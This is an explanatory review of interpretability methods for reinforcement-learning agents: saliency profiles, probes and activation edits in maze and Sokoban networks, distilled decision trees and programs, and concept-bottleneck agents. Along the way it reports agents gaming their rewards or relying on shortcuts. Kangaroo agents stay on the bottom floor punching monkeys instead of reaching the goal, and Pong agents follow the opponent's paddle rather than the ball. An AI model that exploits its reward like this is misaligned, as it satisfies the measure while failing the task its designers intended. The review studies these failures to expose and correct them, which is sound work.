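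The second study used three versions of Pong. One had the usual ball, one added a second ball that earned nothing, and one rewarded the agent for hitting the second ball. Agents concentrated on the first ball when the second was worthless and on the second when it was rewarded. Beylier and colleagues then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach only one ball. The agents mostly went for the ball with the higher saliency, and swapping the balls' colours in training did not change the pattern. Agents with a worthless second ball still went for it sometimes, which was consistent with its remaining saliency.

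The paper attributes the different profiles to the rewards, but its appendix shows that the rewarded second ball passes through the opponent's paddle, while the worthless one bounces off it. This difference in movement could also affect how much an agent relies on the ball. The link between saliency and behaviour holds whatever caused the preference.

The third study used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. Its controller received camera images and proprioception, the body's information about its own position and movement. In one task, a screen showed a colour and the arm had to press the matching button. The agents relied more on proprioception than on vision, possibly because the buttons never moved and the agents could learn their positions through proprioception. Beylier and colleagues then trained new agents with buttons that shifted at random by 10 centimetres, and the buttons were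 significantly more salient for these agents (p = 0.009, with ten agents in each group).

This is weaker evidence than the Breakout result. The agents with moving buttons averaged −4.5 points and the others 76.4, so the comparison is between agents that had learned the task and agents that mostly hadn't. Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically conclusive. Moving the buttons for agents that had trained with fixed ones would test the explanation more directly.

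### How far this answers the criticism

In the Breakout study, the profiles led to a prediction that could have failed, and the experiment that tested it included controls. Almost none of the 46 claims were tested this way. The reasoning can also be stated in the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend: the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned something that depends on their appearance, and its performance therefore collapses when their colour changes.

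Still, it does not contradict the Amidar result, where one agent behaved differently under four changes while its maps stayed almost the same. Beylier and colleagues mostly compare different agents under one change. Profiles may be good for ranking agents by how much they depend on the bricks without showing what a particular agent does with them.

Comparing the same object between agents is also safer than comparing two objects within one agent, because some of an object's share of the saliency reflects its size rather than anything the agent has learned. When Beylier and colleagues made the ball in Pong bigger, its saliency was substantially higher even before training.

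The choice of saliency method still affects the numbers. The main patterns in Breakout and Pong appeared with gradients, with SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and with blurring. But in Pong those three methods put more than 60% of their saliency on the background, while LRP put most of it on the objects. Beylier and colleagues prefer LRP partly for this reason. Its maps are easier to interpret, which makes them more plausible but doesn't make them more faithful. The tests of behaviour and the agreement between methods are better reasons to trust the profiles.

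Someone also has to choose the objects, and an agent may rely on something that isn't an object. For example, a profile has no entry for the distance between the player and an enemy, which Atrey and colleagues varied in Amidar, because that distance has no pixels of its own. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that their method may obscure distances and speeds, and suggest combining it with causal probing of the network.

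## Explaining a trained agent from its internal computations

A saliency map relates the pixels of a frame to the network's output but leaves out the computation in between, which other researchers study directly. In the most convincing studies, they find something inside the network that seems to represent part of the task, read it with a simple formula, change it, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

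### Reading and editing activations

An activation is the number that one unit of a network outputs for a particular input. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every frame. In a convolutional layer, the activations form grids called channels, and each location in a channel corresponds to an area of the image.

A probe is a small model, usually a linear one, that a researcher trains to predict some fact from an agent's activations. Training the probe does not alter the agent. If the fact has several possible values, such as left and right, the probe calculates a score for each value k and predicts the one with the highest score:

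l_k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of activations and w_k is the probe's list of weights for value k. Suppose g is (2, 1), the weights for "left" are (1, −1) and those for "right" are (−1, 2). "Left" scores 1 and "right" scores 0, so the probe predicts that the agent will turn left.

An intervention changes the activations while the agent is running. The simplest kind adds the weights for the value the researcher wants. Adding (−1, 2) to g gives (1, 3), so "right" now scores 5 and "left" scores −2. If the agent then turns right, the network was probably using this information to choose its direction. If it still turns left, this choice may not have depended on the information, even though the activations contained it.

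*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats probe results and intervention results as different kinds of evidence. A probe shows an association between activations and a fact, while an intervention shows the effect of changing the activations. A probe can succeed by computing the answer itself, so researchers compare it with a second probe that receives only the agent's original input.

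### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that other researchers had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. Its network has 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese was always within the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is somewhere else, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

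The team looked at a layer about halfway through the network. This layer has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in total. The team inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that were most active where the cheese was.

They tested these channels by replacing their activations with ones recorded in a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, replacements from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Over 200 mazes, these replacements changed the agent's most likely action at the fork between the cheese and the corner in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze. The channels evidently carry the cheese's location and a little other information.

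A comparison with 11 randomly chosen channels was less clear. Replacing the cheese channels with activations from random mazes changed the action probabilities by 1.26% on average, compared with 0.54% for the random channels. Mini and colleagues call these results somewhat weaker than expected. They point out that the same average could come from many tiny changes or a few decisive ones.

They then set a single activation in one of the channels, number 55, to 5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the direct path to each target square and calculated the geometric mean of the action probabilities along it:

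P = (π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_{t−1}|s_{t−1}))^{1/t}

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, P averaged 0.647 per step when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. At 0.695 per step, the agent would follow a ten-step path without deviating only about 3% of the time, though it could still arrive by a detour. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

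The paper describes the channels as representations of the agent's goal, but they may only represent where the cheese is. In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the layer's activations differ with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to do so. In most of the mazes the paper shows, subtracting it had the same effect as hiding the cheese. One would expect this if the edit affects whether the network detects cheese rather than how strongly the agent pursues it.

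### Finding and changing plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. An agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) plays it well. It has three ConvLSTM layers and runs through them three times before each action. DRC is model-free, meaning its designers did not give it a separate model for predicting the consequences of actions. Yet it solves more puzzles when it has to wait a few steps before moving, which suggests it may be using the time to plan.

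Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside the network. They guessed that, for each square, the network stores the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each value can be up, down, left or right, or "never" if the agent won't do so.

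The network's layers have the same 8 by 8 layout as the puzzle, with 32 activations at each location, so a probe for one square needs only 32 × 5 = 160 weights. The probes predicted both facts far better than probes trained on the puzzle's input alone. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares barely helped, which suggests that the network stores each fact at the matching location.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the puzzle, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed when they reached an obstacle. When the agent had to wait five steps, the arrows matched its later actions better.

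To test whether the agent follows these plans, the researchers built levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally takes. At every step, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. They made 25 levels with two routes for the agent and 25 with two routes for a box, then rotated and mirrored them to get 200 of each. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

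| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets of weights. Perhaps any large disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. But the probe weights worked much better, which is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plans the probes found.

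*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar study on difficult ordinary levels instead of specially built ones. The table shows how well four probes predicted the agent's future and how often editing the activations changed its action as intended.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy of prediction (F1) | Edits that worked |
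|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% |

The edits give almost no support for the idea that the network uses its prediction of the next box to choose its actions, although without the second column of figures one might conclude that it does. The score for box directions is an underestimate in one respect, because some edits specified pushes that would have left a box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the score rose to 82.5%.

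### From labels to an algorithm

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the same network and found they could read its plans without probes. They labelled all 96 channels of its hidden state by hand, 32 in each layer. Twenty channels show where a box will move in a particular direction, ten do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Another eight hold the agent's next action, and eight mark things such as targets. They could not work out what the other 21 represent.

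They tested the labels by stopping channels from carrying information from one step to the next. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. For a fairer comparison, they also did this to 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the drop was 41.3%.

Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing through the earlier probes. Direct edits succeeded 86.3% of the time for box directions and 53.2% for agent directions, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for edits through the probes. According to the paper, this is because the probes had also given weight to channels that merely tend to be active at the same time as the plan.

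Once they knew what the channels meant, the researchers could work out from the weights between them how the network builds a plan:

1. The first layers detect the boxes, the targets and the agent, and activate a few squares of path beside them.
2. Other weights extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning.
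3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. These spread back along the path and erase it, which lets another route take over.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins.
5. The agent's own path follows from the boxes' paths, and a last group of channels picks out its next move.

This account makes predictions that a list of labels could not. For example, the agent usually takes the shortest route, and the account predicts that this happens because the two ends of a short route meet sooner, not because the network compares lengths. The researchers tested this by writing two unfinished routes into the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. The test used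 only one puzzle, but the result would be hard to explain if the network were comparing total lengths.

They also used the explanation to fix the network's failure on larger puzzles. It had trained on 10 by 10 grids, and on larger ones its paths faded before they reached the target. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the paths by 1.2 let it solve zigzag puzzles up to 25 squares wide, compared with 15 before.

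The findings also bear on whether the network searches, meaning that it compares several plans and chooses the best. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that it does not. The 2025 study found that competing paths are active at the same time and that a mechanism chooses between them, which comes close to search. Whether it qualifies depends on whether the strength of an activation counts as an evaluation of a plan.

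### What the procedure adds, and at what cost

In Sokoban, a map of selected regions might highlight a box, a target and the walls between them. It would not show the route, which often crosses empty floor that looks like any other floor. The internal account answers the third of the four questions about an agent by showing how the agent gets from the puzzle to an action. It also partly answers the fourth, since it correctly predicted what the agent would do with two half-finished routes.

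Finding these answers takes a lot of work. The Sokoban network has only 1.29 million parameters, but people still had to inspect its channels one by one. A simple automatic labelling method found similar channels in four more networks trained from different starting points, but on the original network it matched the hand-made labels for box and agent channels only moderately well (an F1 score of 73.7%).

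AI systems may take over more of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents the trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms internal plans. The group had no web access. Du and Chung had divided Bush and colleagues' paper into 11 findings, and the group rediscovered 8.33 of them on average. It did best at finding representations with probes and worse at interventions, and it missed that the network plans from both ends. Bush and colleagues' paper may have been in the language models' training data, although other research systems built on some of the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings.

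The explanations are also incomplete. Mini and colleagues found 11 useful channels in one layer of the maze network but did not trace how earlier layers compute them or later layers use them. The Sokoban account covers more of its network, but it doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why slightly changing an obstacle's shape or moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the network's plan.

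Probing also depends on a good guess about what to look for. Bush and colleagues chose their two facts in advance, so they could have wrongly concluded that a network had no plans if it stored them in another form. Du and Chung saw this problem in the less successful research systems, which chose unsuitable things to probe for early on and never recovered. Inspecting every channel depends less on a first guess, but the researcher still has to recognise the pattern. This is unusually easy in Sokoban and the maze, because a researcher can compare a channel with the game square by square.

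It is unclear how well the procedure will work on more complicated agents. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations of this kind come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Researchers have started to probe larger systems. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probes driving agents for their plans and predictions about surrounding vehicles, and *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses linear probes to monitor a robot policy as it runs. A probe that predicts well can be a useful monitor even if nobody knows whether the robot uses the information the probe reads.

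### Could it explain a selective agent's controller?

AttentionAgent's controller seems a natural candidate for this kind of analysis because it has only 16 units and receives only 20 numbers per frame, but no published study appears to have probed it or edited its memory. Tang and colleagues only suspected that it uses fixed patches as anchors, and Pinto only suspected that it dodges fireballs by moving rhythmically.

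The closest work is on other agents with memory. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) converted policies for seven Atari games and three control tasks into finite-state machines, which are lists of possible memory states with rules for moving between them. Earlier researchers had reduced these machines to the fewest possible states, which can merge states that mean different things. Danesh and colleagues instead simplified them in ways that preserve the policy's main decision points.

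Probing could test Pinto's suspicion. The controller's memory consists of 32 numbers, two per unit. A researcher could train one probe to predict from these numbers how soon the agent will next change direction, and compare it with a second probe that receives only the current patch positions. The researcher could then edit the memory so that the first probe predicts an earlier turn, without moving the fireballs. If the agent then turned early, and random edits of the same size did not have this effect, its memory would be controlling at least part of its timing.

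Because the controller is small, a researcher could disable each of its 16 units in turn, and even all 120 pairs. But its units don't form a grid that can be laid over the screen, so they would be harder to label than the Sokoban agent's channels. With so few units, each may also contribute to several calculations, so an edit meant to change the timing could disturb other calculations.

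## Decision trees, programs and concept bottlenecks as readable policies

A researcher can give an agent a policy that people can read, such as a decision tree or a short program, instead of having to work out what a trained controller's activations mean. People can then see how the policy turns features into actions, a step that selective attention leaves inside a neural network. The difficulty is then in obtaining the features, because a rule about the ball's position needs something to supply that position.

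### A decision tree in five lines

In the control task MountainCar, a car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. The engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The agent receives two numbers, the car's position and its velocity, which is negative when the car rolls left. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, trained a decision tree for a version of this task in which the agent also chooses how hard to push. The tree's main rule is to push in the direction the car is already moving. Here is a simplified tree with the same rule and invented numbers:

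```
if velocity < 0:
    if position < -0.8: push left gently
    else: push left hard
else:
    push right hard
```

Each condition or final action in a tree is a node, and the final actions are also called leaves. This tree has five nodes, three of them leaves.

Suppose the car is at position −0.5 with a velocity of −0.02. The velocity is below 0, so the second line applies. The position is not below −0.8, so the agent goes to the third line and pushes left hard, away from the goal. A saliency map that marked the car wouldn't explain this push. The tree shows that the agent pushes left because the car is rolling left, and that it would push right at any velocity of 0 or more. The reader still has to infer why the rule works from the shape of the valley.

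### Copying a network into a tree

Decision trees are hard to train by trial and error, so researchers often use distillation, which trains a simpler model to imitate one that is already trained. Trees account for 17 of the 34 readable imitations in Saulières's survey.

The simplest form of distillation records the network playing and trains a tree on the recordings. This tends to fail because the tree's first small mistakes lead to situations the network never gets into, so the recordings contain no example of what to do there. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this in a method called VIPER:

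1. Run the network, and record each state and the action the network chose.
2. Draw a training set from the records, favouring states where a mistake would be costly, and train a tree on it.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches. Add this to the records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the best tree.

An older method, DAGGER, already collected data this way. VIPER adds the preference for costly states, which it weights by:

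ℓ(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a)

V(s) is the future reward expected if the network stays in control from state s. Q(s,a) is the reward expected if the agent first takes action a, and its minimum is the value for the worst action. If the ball in Pong is far away, the expected reward might be 0.90 with the network in control and 0.89 after the worst action, which gives a weight of 0.01. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, the expected rewards might be 0.90 and −0.10, which gives a weight of 1. VIPER would then draw the second state 100 times as often as the first.

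Bastani and colleagues constructed an example to show why counting all mistakes equally can go wrong. A policy that disagrees with the best policy only in the state where it should have turned towards the reward earns nothing, while another that disagrees almost everywhere earns nearly the full reward.

| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 200 | 200 | 3 |
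| Toy Pong (one paddle and a wall) | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The scores in the first three rows are the highest possible. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score in Atari Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER.

Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted policies whose properties they could prove. In toy Pong, their verification software found that the paddle controlled by their decision tree may oscillate and miss when the ball starts near the edge of the screen. They added one node at the top of the tree to handle this case, and the software then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took about five seconds.

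### Copying a network into a program

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (PIRL; Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) distils networks into short programs. A person first writes a "sketch", a set of grammar rules that limits the program's form. For the racing game TORCS, the sketch allows conditions that switch between PID controllers, which are standard engineering formulas that correct an error using its current size, recent total and rate of change.

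The search starts from a program that roughly imitates a trained network. It repeatedly tries programs with a similar structure and keeps the one whose outputs are closest to the network's. Like VIPER, it adds situations that the program encounters while driving, and it stops when the reward no longer improves.

One of the resulting programs controls acceleration using only two of the 29 available sensors. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre of the track, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44, and otherwise for 0.40. It then calculates:

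acceleration = 3.97 × (target − speed) + 0.01 × (sum of recent gaps) + 48.79 × (previous speed − speed)

"Speed" here is the engine speed, and a gap is the difference between that speed and the target. A reader can check by hand what the program would do at any engine speed.

The programs were slower than the network, with lap times of 61.6 seconds compared with 54.3 on the easier of two tracks, and 158.9 seconds compared with 109.7 on the harder one. But on four tracks that neither had trained on, the programs finished every race and the networks crashed in every one. Verma and colleagues also blocked the readings of the two sensors named above half the time. On the easier track, the program then drove 1,976 metres before crashing, while the network drove 21.

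Much of the program's success probably came from the sketch, which gave it human knowledge about how to control a car. Without the sketch, the search found no program that could complete a lap. The network was needed too. With the sketch but no network to imitate, the search found a program that took 127 seconds on the easier track, but within the 12-hour limit it found none that could finish the harder one.

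### Replacing the network or accompanying it

Saulières classifies both VIPER and PIRL as surrogate models, meaning readable substitutes that help people understand an opaque policy. Verma and colleagues, however, describe the PIRL program as replacing the network. Faithfulness depends on whether the program or the network chooses the actions.

A decision tree distilled from a network is an interpretable policy if it replaces the network. The tree then determines every action, so a person who traces a decision correctly can see how the inputs led to it. If the network still chooses the actions, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and can misrepresent how the network chooses them.

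In Toy Pong, for example, the tree's paddle oscillated and missed in a case where the network did not fail. Anyone using the tree to explain the network would have reported a flaw that the network did not have, but once the tree was in control, the flaw was real and worth repairing.

In Atari Pong, a tree could mislead people without making any visible mistakes. The network received images, while Bastani and colleagues' tree received a few numbers describing the ball and the player's own paddle, but not the opponent's paddle. If the network relied on the opponent's paddle, as other Pong agents do, people reading the tree would have wrongly attributed the network's moves to the ball's position. Bastani and colleagues did not test the network for this, so it is only a possibility, but the tree's perfect score does not rule it out.

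Matching scores are weak evidence that two policies work the same way. VIPER's weighting lets the tree differ from the network in states where the choice of action matters little, which is sensible if the tree will replace the network but less so if it is meant to explain it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled a network for LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, into a tree that averaged 233 points to the network's 149. The tree plays better, but it must be acting differently, so its higher score is a reason to doubt it as an explanation of the network.

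Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, designed a distillation method for explaining an existing policy. It trains a simple policy, such as a weighted sum of the features, with two aims. One is to favour actions that the original policy's reward estimates rate highly, and the other is to keep this difference small:

L = Σ (π_simple(a|s) − π_original(a|s))²

The sum covers the probabilities of all actions in all states. Dispoto and colleagues say they want the most similar simple policy rather than the best one. Their method can also learn from recorded experience, while VIPER and PIRL need a network they can keep querying. They report that it can outperform plain imitation, particularly in financial trading, where a few decisions determine most of the profit.

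Even a policy that perfectly imitates another on the recorded states may choose its actions for different reasons, as with the brake-light car and one that brakes for pedestrians.

### Training the tree directly

Marton and colleagues avoid copying altogether. Their method, SYMPOL, trains a tree by reinforcement learning from the start. The obstacle is the same one that led Tang and colleagues to train AttentionAgent by evolution: hard choices have no useful gradient. In SYMPOL, each condition compares one feature x with a threshold τ:

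condition = round(σ(x − τ))

The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and rounding makes it a yes or a no. The gradient used to adjust the tree is approximate because it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of σ. The tree itself always uses the hard yes-or-no conditions, during and after training, so no conversion is needed that could introduce errors. A neural network estimates future reward during training but does not choose actions.

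The table compares SYMPOL with a neural network and with trees distilled from that network, at maximum depths of five and eight conditions. Scores are averages over 25 test episodes, and higher is better even when they are negative.

| Task | Network | SYMPOL | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −97 | −75 |
| MountainCar | 95 | 94 | 97 | 96 |
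| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −1,251 | −854 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −57 | −197 | −150 |

SYMPOL came close to the network in three tasks and did much better than the distilled trees in Pendulum. In LunarLander, all of these trees did badly. SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average, compared with 60 and 292 for the distilled ones. Ringer and Tokic's LunarLander tree, which scored 233, could have up to 1,024 leaves, so the other trees' smaller size may partly explain their poor results.

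Reading a SYMPOL tree also revealed a failure before anyone tested for it. In the grid game DistShift, the agent has to reach a goal while avoiding lava, and the goal and lava stay in the same places during training. The tree solved the game, but its conditions only kept an empty square on the agent's left and stopped it from stepping into lava. It had learned to follow the wall, with no general rule for finding the goal. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did agents with neural networks. A tree retrained with random positions contained conditions for recognising the goal and solved the changed versions.

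Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, train a small network whose units output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs, then translate it into a decision tree. The translated policies were at least competitive with those from PIRL-style searches, and often far better. However, each condition in the tree may combine several features, as in 0.3 × position + 1.2 × velocity > 0.1, which is harder to interpret than a condition on velocity alone.

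SYMPOL, the method for training trees directly, no longer depends on one algorithm. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes it as compatible with any gradient-based reinforcement learning method. The scores above still suggest that a small tree cannot replace a network in every task.

### Passing on named objects and relations

MountainCar supplies position and velocity directly, but an agent that works from images has to get such quantities from somewhere. A concept bottleneck is a layer that passes on only quantities with a name people understand. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots with two such layers:

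1. An object extractor lists the objects in each frame, with their type, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation.
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations from this list, such as the speed of an object or the distance between two of them.
3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these quantities. VIPER then distils it into a tree, which takes over.

OCCAM also uses masks to limit an agent's input to objects, but it passes the masked input to an ordinary convolutional network. In a SCoBot, a person can trace a decision from the objects to the action. In one frame of a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right because its horizontal distance from the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

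People can also change which concepts the agent uses. Delfosse and colleagues guided some SCoBots by removing concepts they considered unnecessary and, in some games, adding rewards based on the remaining ones. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tend to stay there. The guided agent, which got an extra reward for moving closer to the baby, completed the level.

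| Game | Network with full image | SCoBots | Guided SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as the networks in all nine games they tested. This seems fair for most games, but guidance lowered the score in Boxing. The networks were also weak baselines in some of the other games. In an older version of Kangaroo, which does not randomly repeat the player's actions, the same kind of network scored 13,297.

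### How SCoBots exposed the Pong shortcut

Reading the decision tree of an unguided SCoBot in Pong showed that the agent relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, and that the heights of the ball and that paddle have a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable cue.

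They tested this by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The SCoBot's score fell to the level of random play. So did the scores of ordinary networks, even though their saliency maps had looked sensible.

The tree explained only its own agent, so this test was needed to show whether the networks had a similar weakness. Making the opponent invisible also makes the picture unfamiliar, which could cause some of the drop, so Delfosse and colleagues used a second version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They argue that the results from both versions cast doubt on the saliency maps.

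Removing the opponent from the list of objects fixed the problem, and the resulting SCoBots could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. In ordinary Pong, the guided agent scored 17.5, about the same as before. It had learned to return steep shots that the opponent has trouble reaching, without knowing where the opponent is. The shortcut was therefore unnecessary for a good score, even though training had favoured it.

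Removing an input in this way requires knowing which one to remove. The tree's condition included the opponent's paddle, while a saliency map that highlighted all three moving objects gave no reason to suspect one more than the others.

### Trees that are too large to read

A person can trace one decision even in a very large tree. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, each decision passes through only ten conditions. Understanding the whole policy is much harder, because the other 1,013 conditions determine what happens in other states. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that VIPER's trees always provide the rules behind an action, but that deep ones are not simulatable.

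Some of this size is avoidable. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best balance of size and performance. Ringer and Tokic, in a study still under revision in 2026, try to shrink trees after distillation. Their most successful method counts how often the agent visits each node, removes the least visited ones, and runs the agent again. If the score has fallen too far, the method restores the nodes and tries removing fewer. This check matters because a rarely visited node can still be crucial, for example in an emergency.

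In CartPole, the method cut a tree from eight leaves to six without lowering its score. The table shows selected steps for a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, where the original network averaged 262.

| Leaves | Average score | Share of network's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70% |

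A tree with 32 leaves has 31 conditions, which a patient reader could work through. It also scored higher than the trees with 116 and 126 leaves. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning sometimes helps by removing branches that fit the training data too closely. But the scores have standard deviations between 91 and 164 points, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Harder tasks leave less room for pruning. In Half-cheetah, a tree limited to 1,024 leaves scored 5,023 before any pruning, while the network scored 8,898. In Walker2D, where a robot walks on two legs, the tree scored 1,815 and the network 3,917. Pruning can also make the tree's choices differ from the network's, as long as the score is preserved, so a pruned tree may be a good replacement for the network but explain it less well.

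Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that the number of leaves is only a stand-in for readability. A larger tree with clear features may be easier to understand than a smaller one with obscure features, and they recommend user studies to test this.

### Where the features come from

PIRL's programs and SYMPOL's trees received ready-made features in these experiments. SCoBots also got their list of objects from software that reads the game's memory, not from the screen. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a less reliable extractor by hiding 5% of the objects and shifting positions at random, typically by about 3 pixels. Agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. These agents used neural networks to choose actions, so the test does not show how well the trees would perform with such errors.

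The list of features also has to include the right quantities. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games. Agents with neural networks did noticeably worse in only one, because a network can calculate a distance from two positions. Some information does not fit in a list of objects, such as the layout of the maze in Ms Pacman, which the player needs to know.

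A feature with a clear name may still be computed by an opaque model. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that recent agents for image-based games often rely on neural networks to find the objects. If such a network mistakes a bright reflection for the ball, the tree will correctly show that the agent moved up because "the ball" was above the paddle, but it will not explain why the network misidentified the reflection.

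Replacing AttentionAgent's controller with a tree would run into a similar problem. A rule such as "if the third patch is to the left of the centre, steer left" would be easy to follow, but the third patch might contain a kerb in one frame and grass in the next.

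## What the two approaches cost and what they give people

The choice between building a readable agent and explaining an opaque one also depends on what each requires, and on whether people end up understanding the agent. Rudin (2018) makes a well-known argument for building readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. Her argument is about decisions with serious consequences, such as granting parole or diagnosing an illness.

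### Rudin's argument

Rudin first argues that explanations of black boxes must sometimes be wrong. She defines an explanation as a second model that reproduces most of what the black box does. If the explanation always agreed with the black box, nobody would need the black box, so any explanation people use alongside one must disagree with it somewhere. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user can't tell which cases fall in the other 10%.

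A second model that makes the same predictions as the first may still use different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. In that case, a model based on race could match the scores fairly well and still be the wrong explanation for them.

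Her second argument is that people often assume, without showing it, that interpretable models are less accurate. On records from Broward County in Florida, three short rules did about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and correcting the data improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did.

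She also suggests why accurate simple models may be common. The data often allow many models nearly as accurate as the best one, a group she calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read, though finding it may be hard.

### Applying the argument to pixels

Games are low-stakes, so Rudin's conclusion does not directly apply to an agent that plays CarRacing. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same distinction and counts handwriting recognition and online advertising as low-stakes. Steering a real car from camera images is high-stakes, and agents in games are an inexpensive way to test whether Rudin's argument would hold there.

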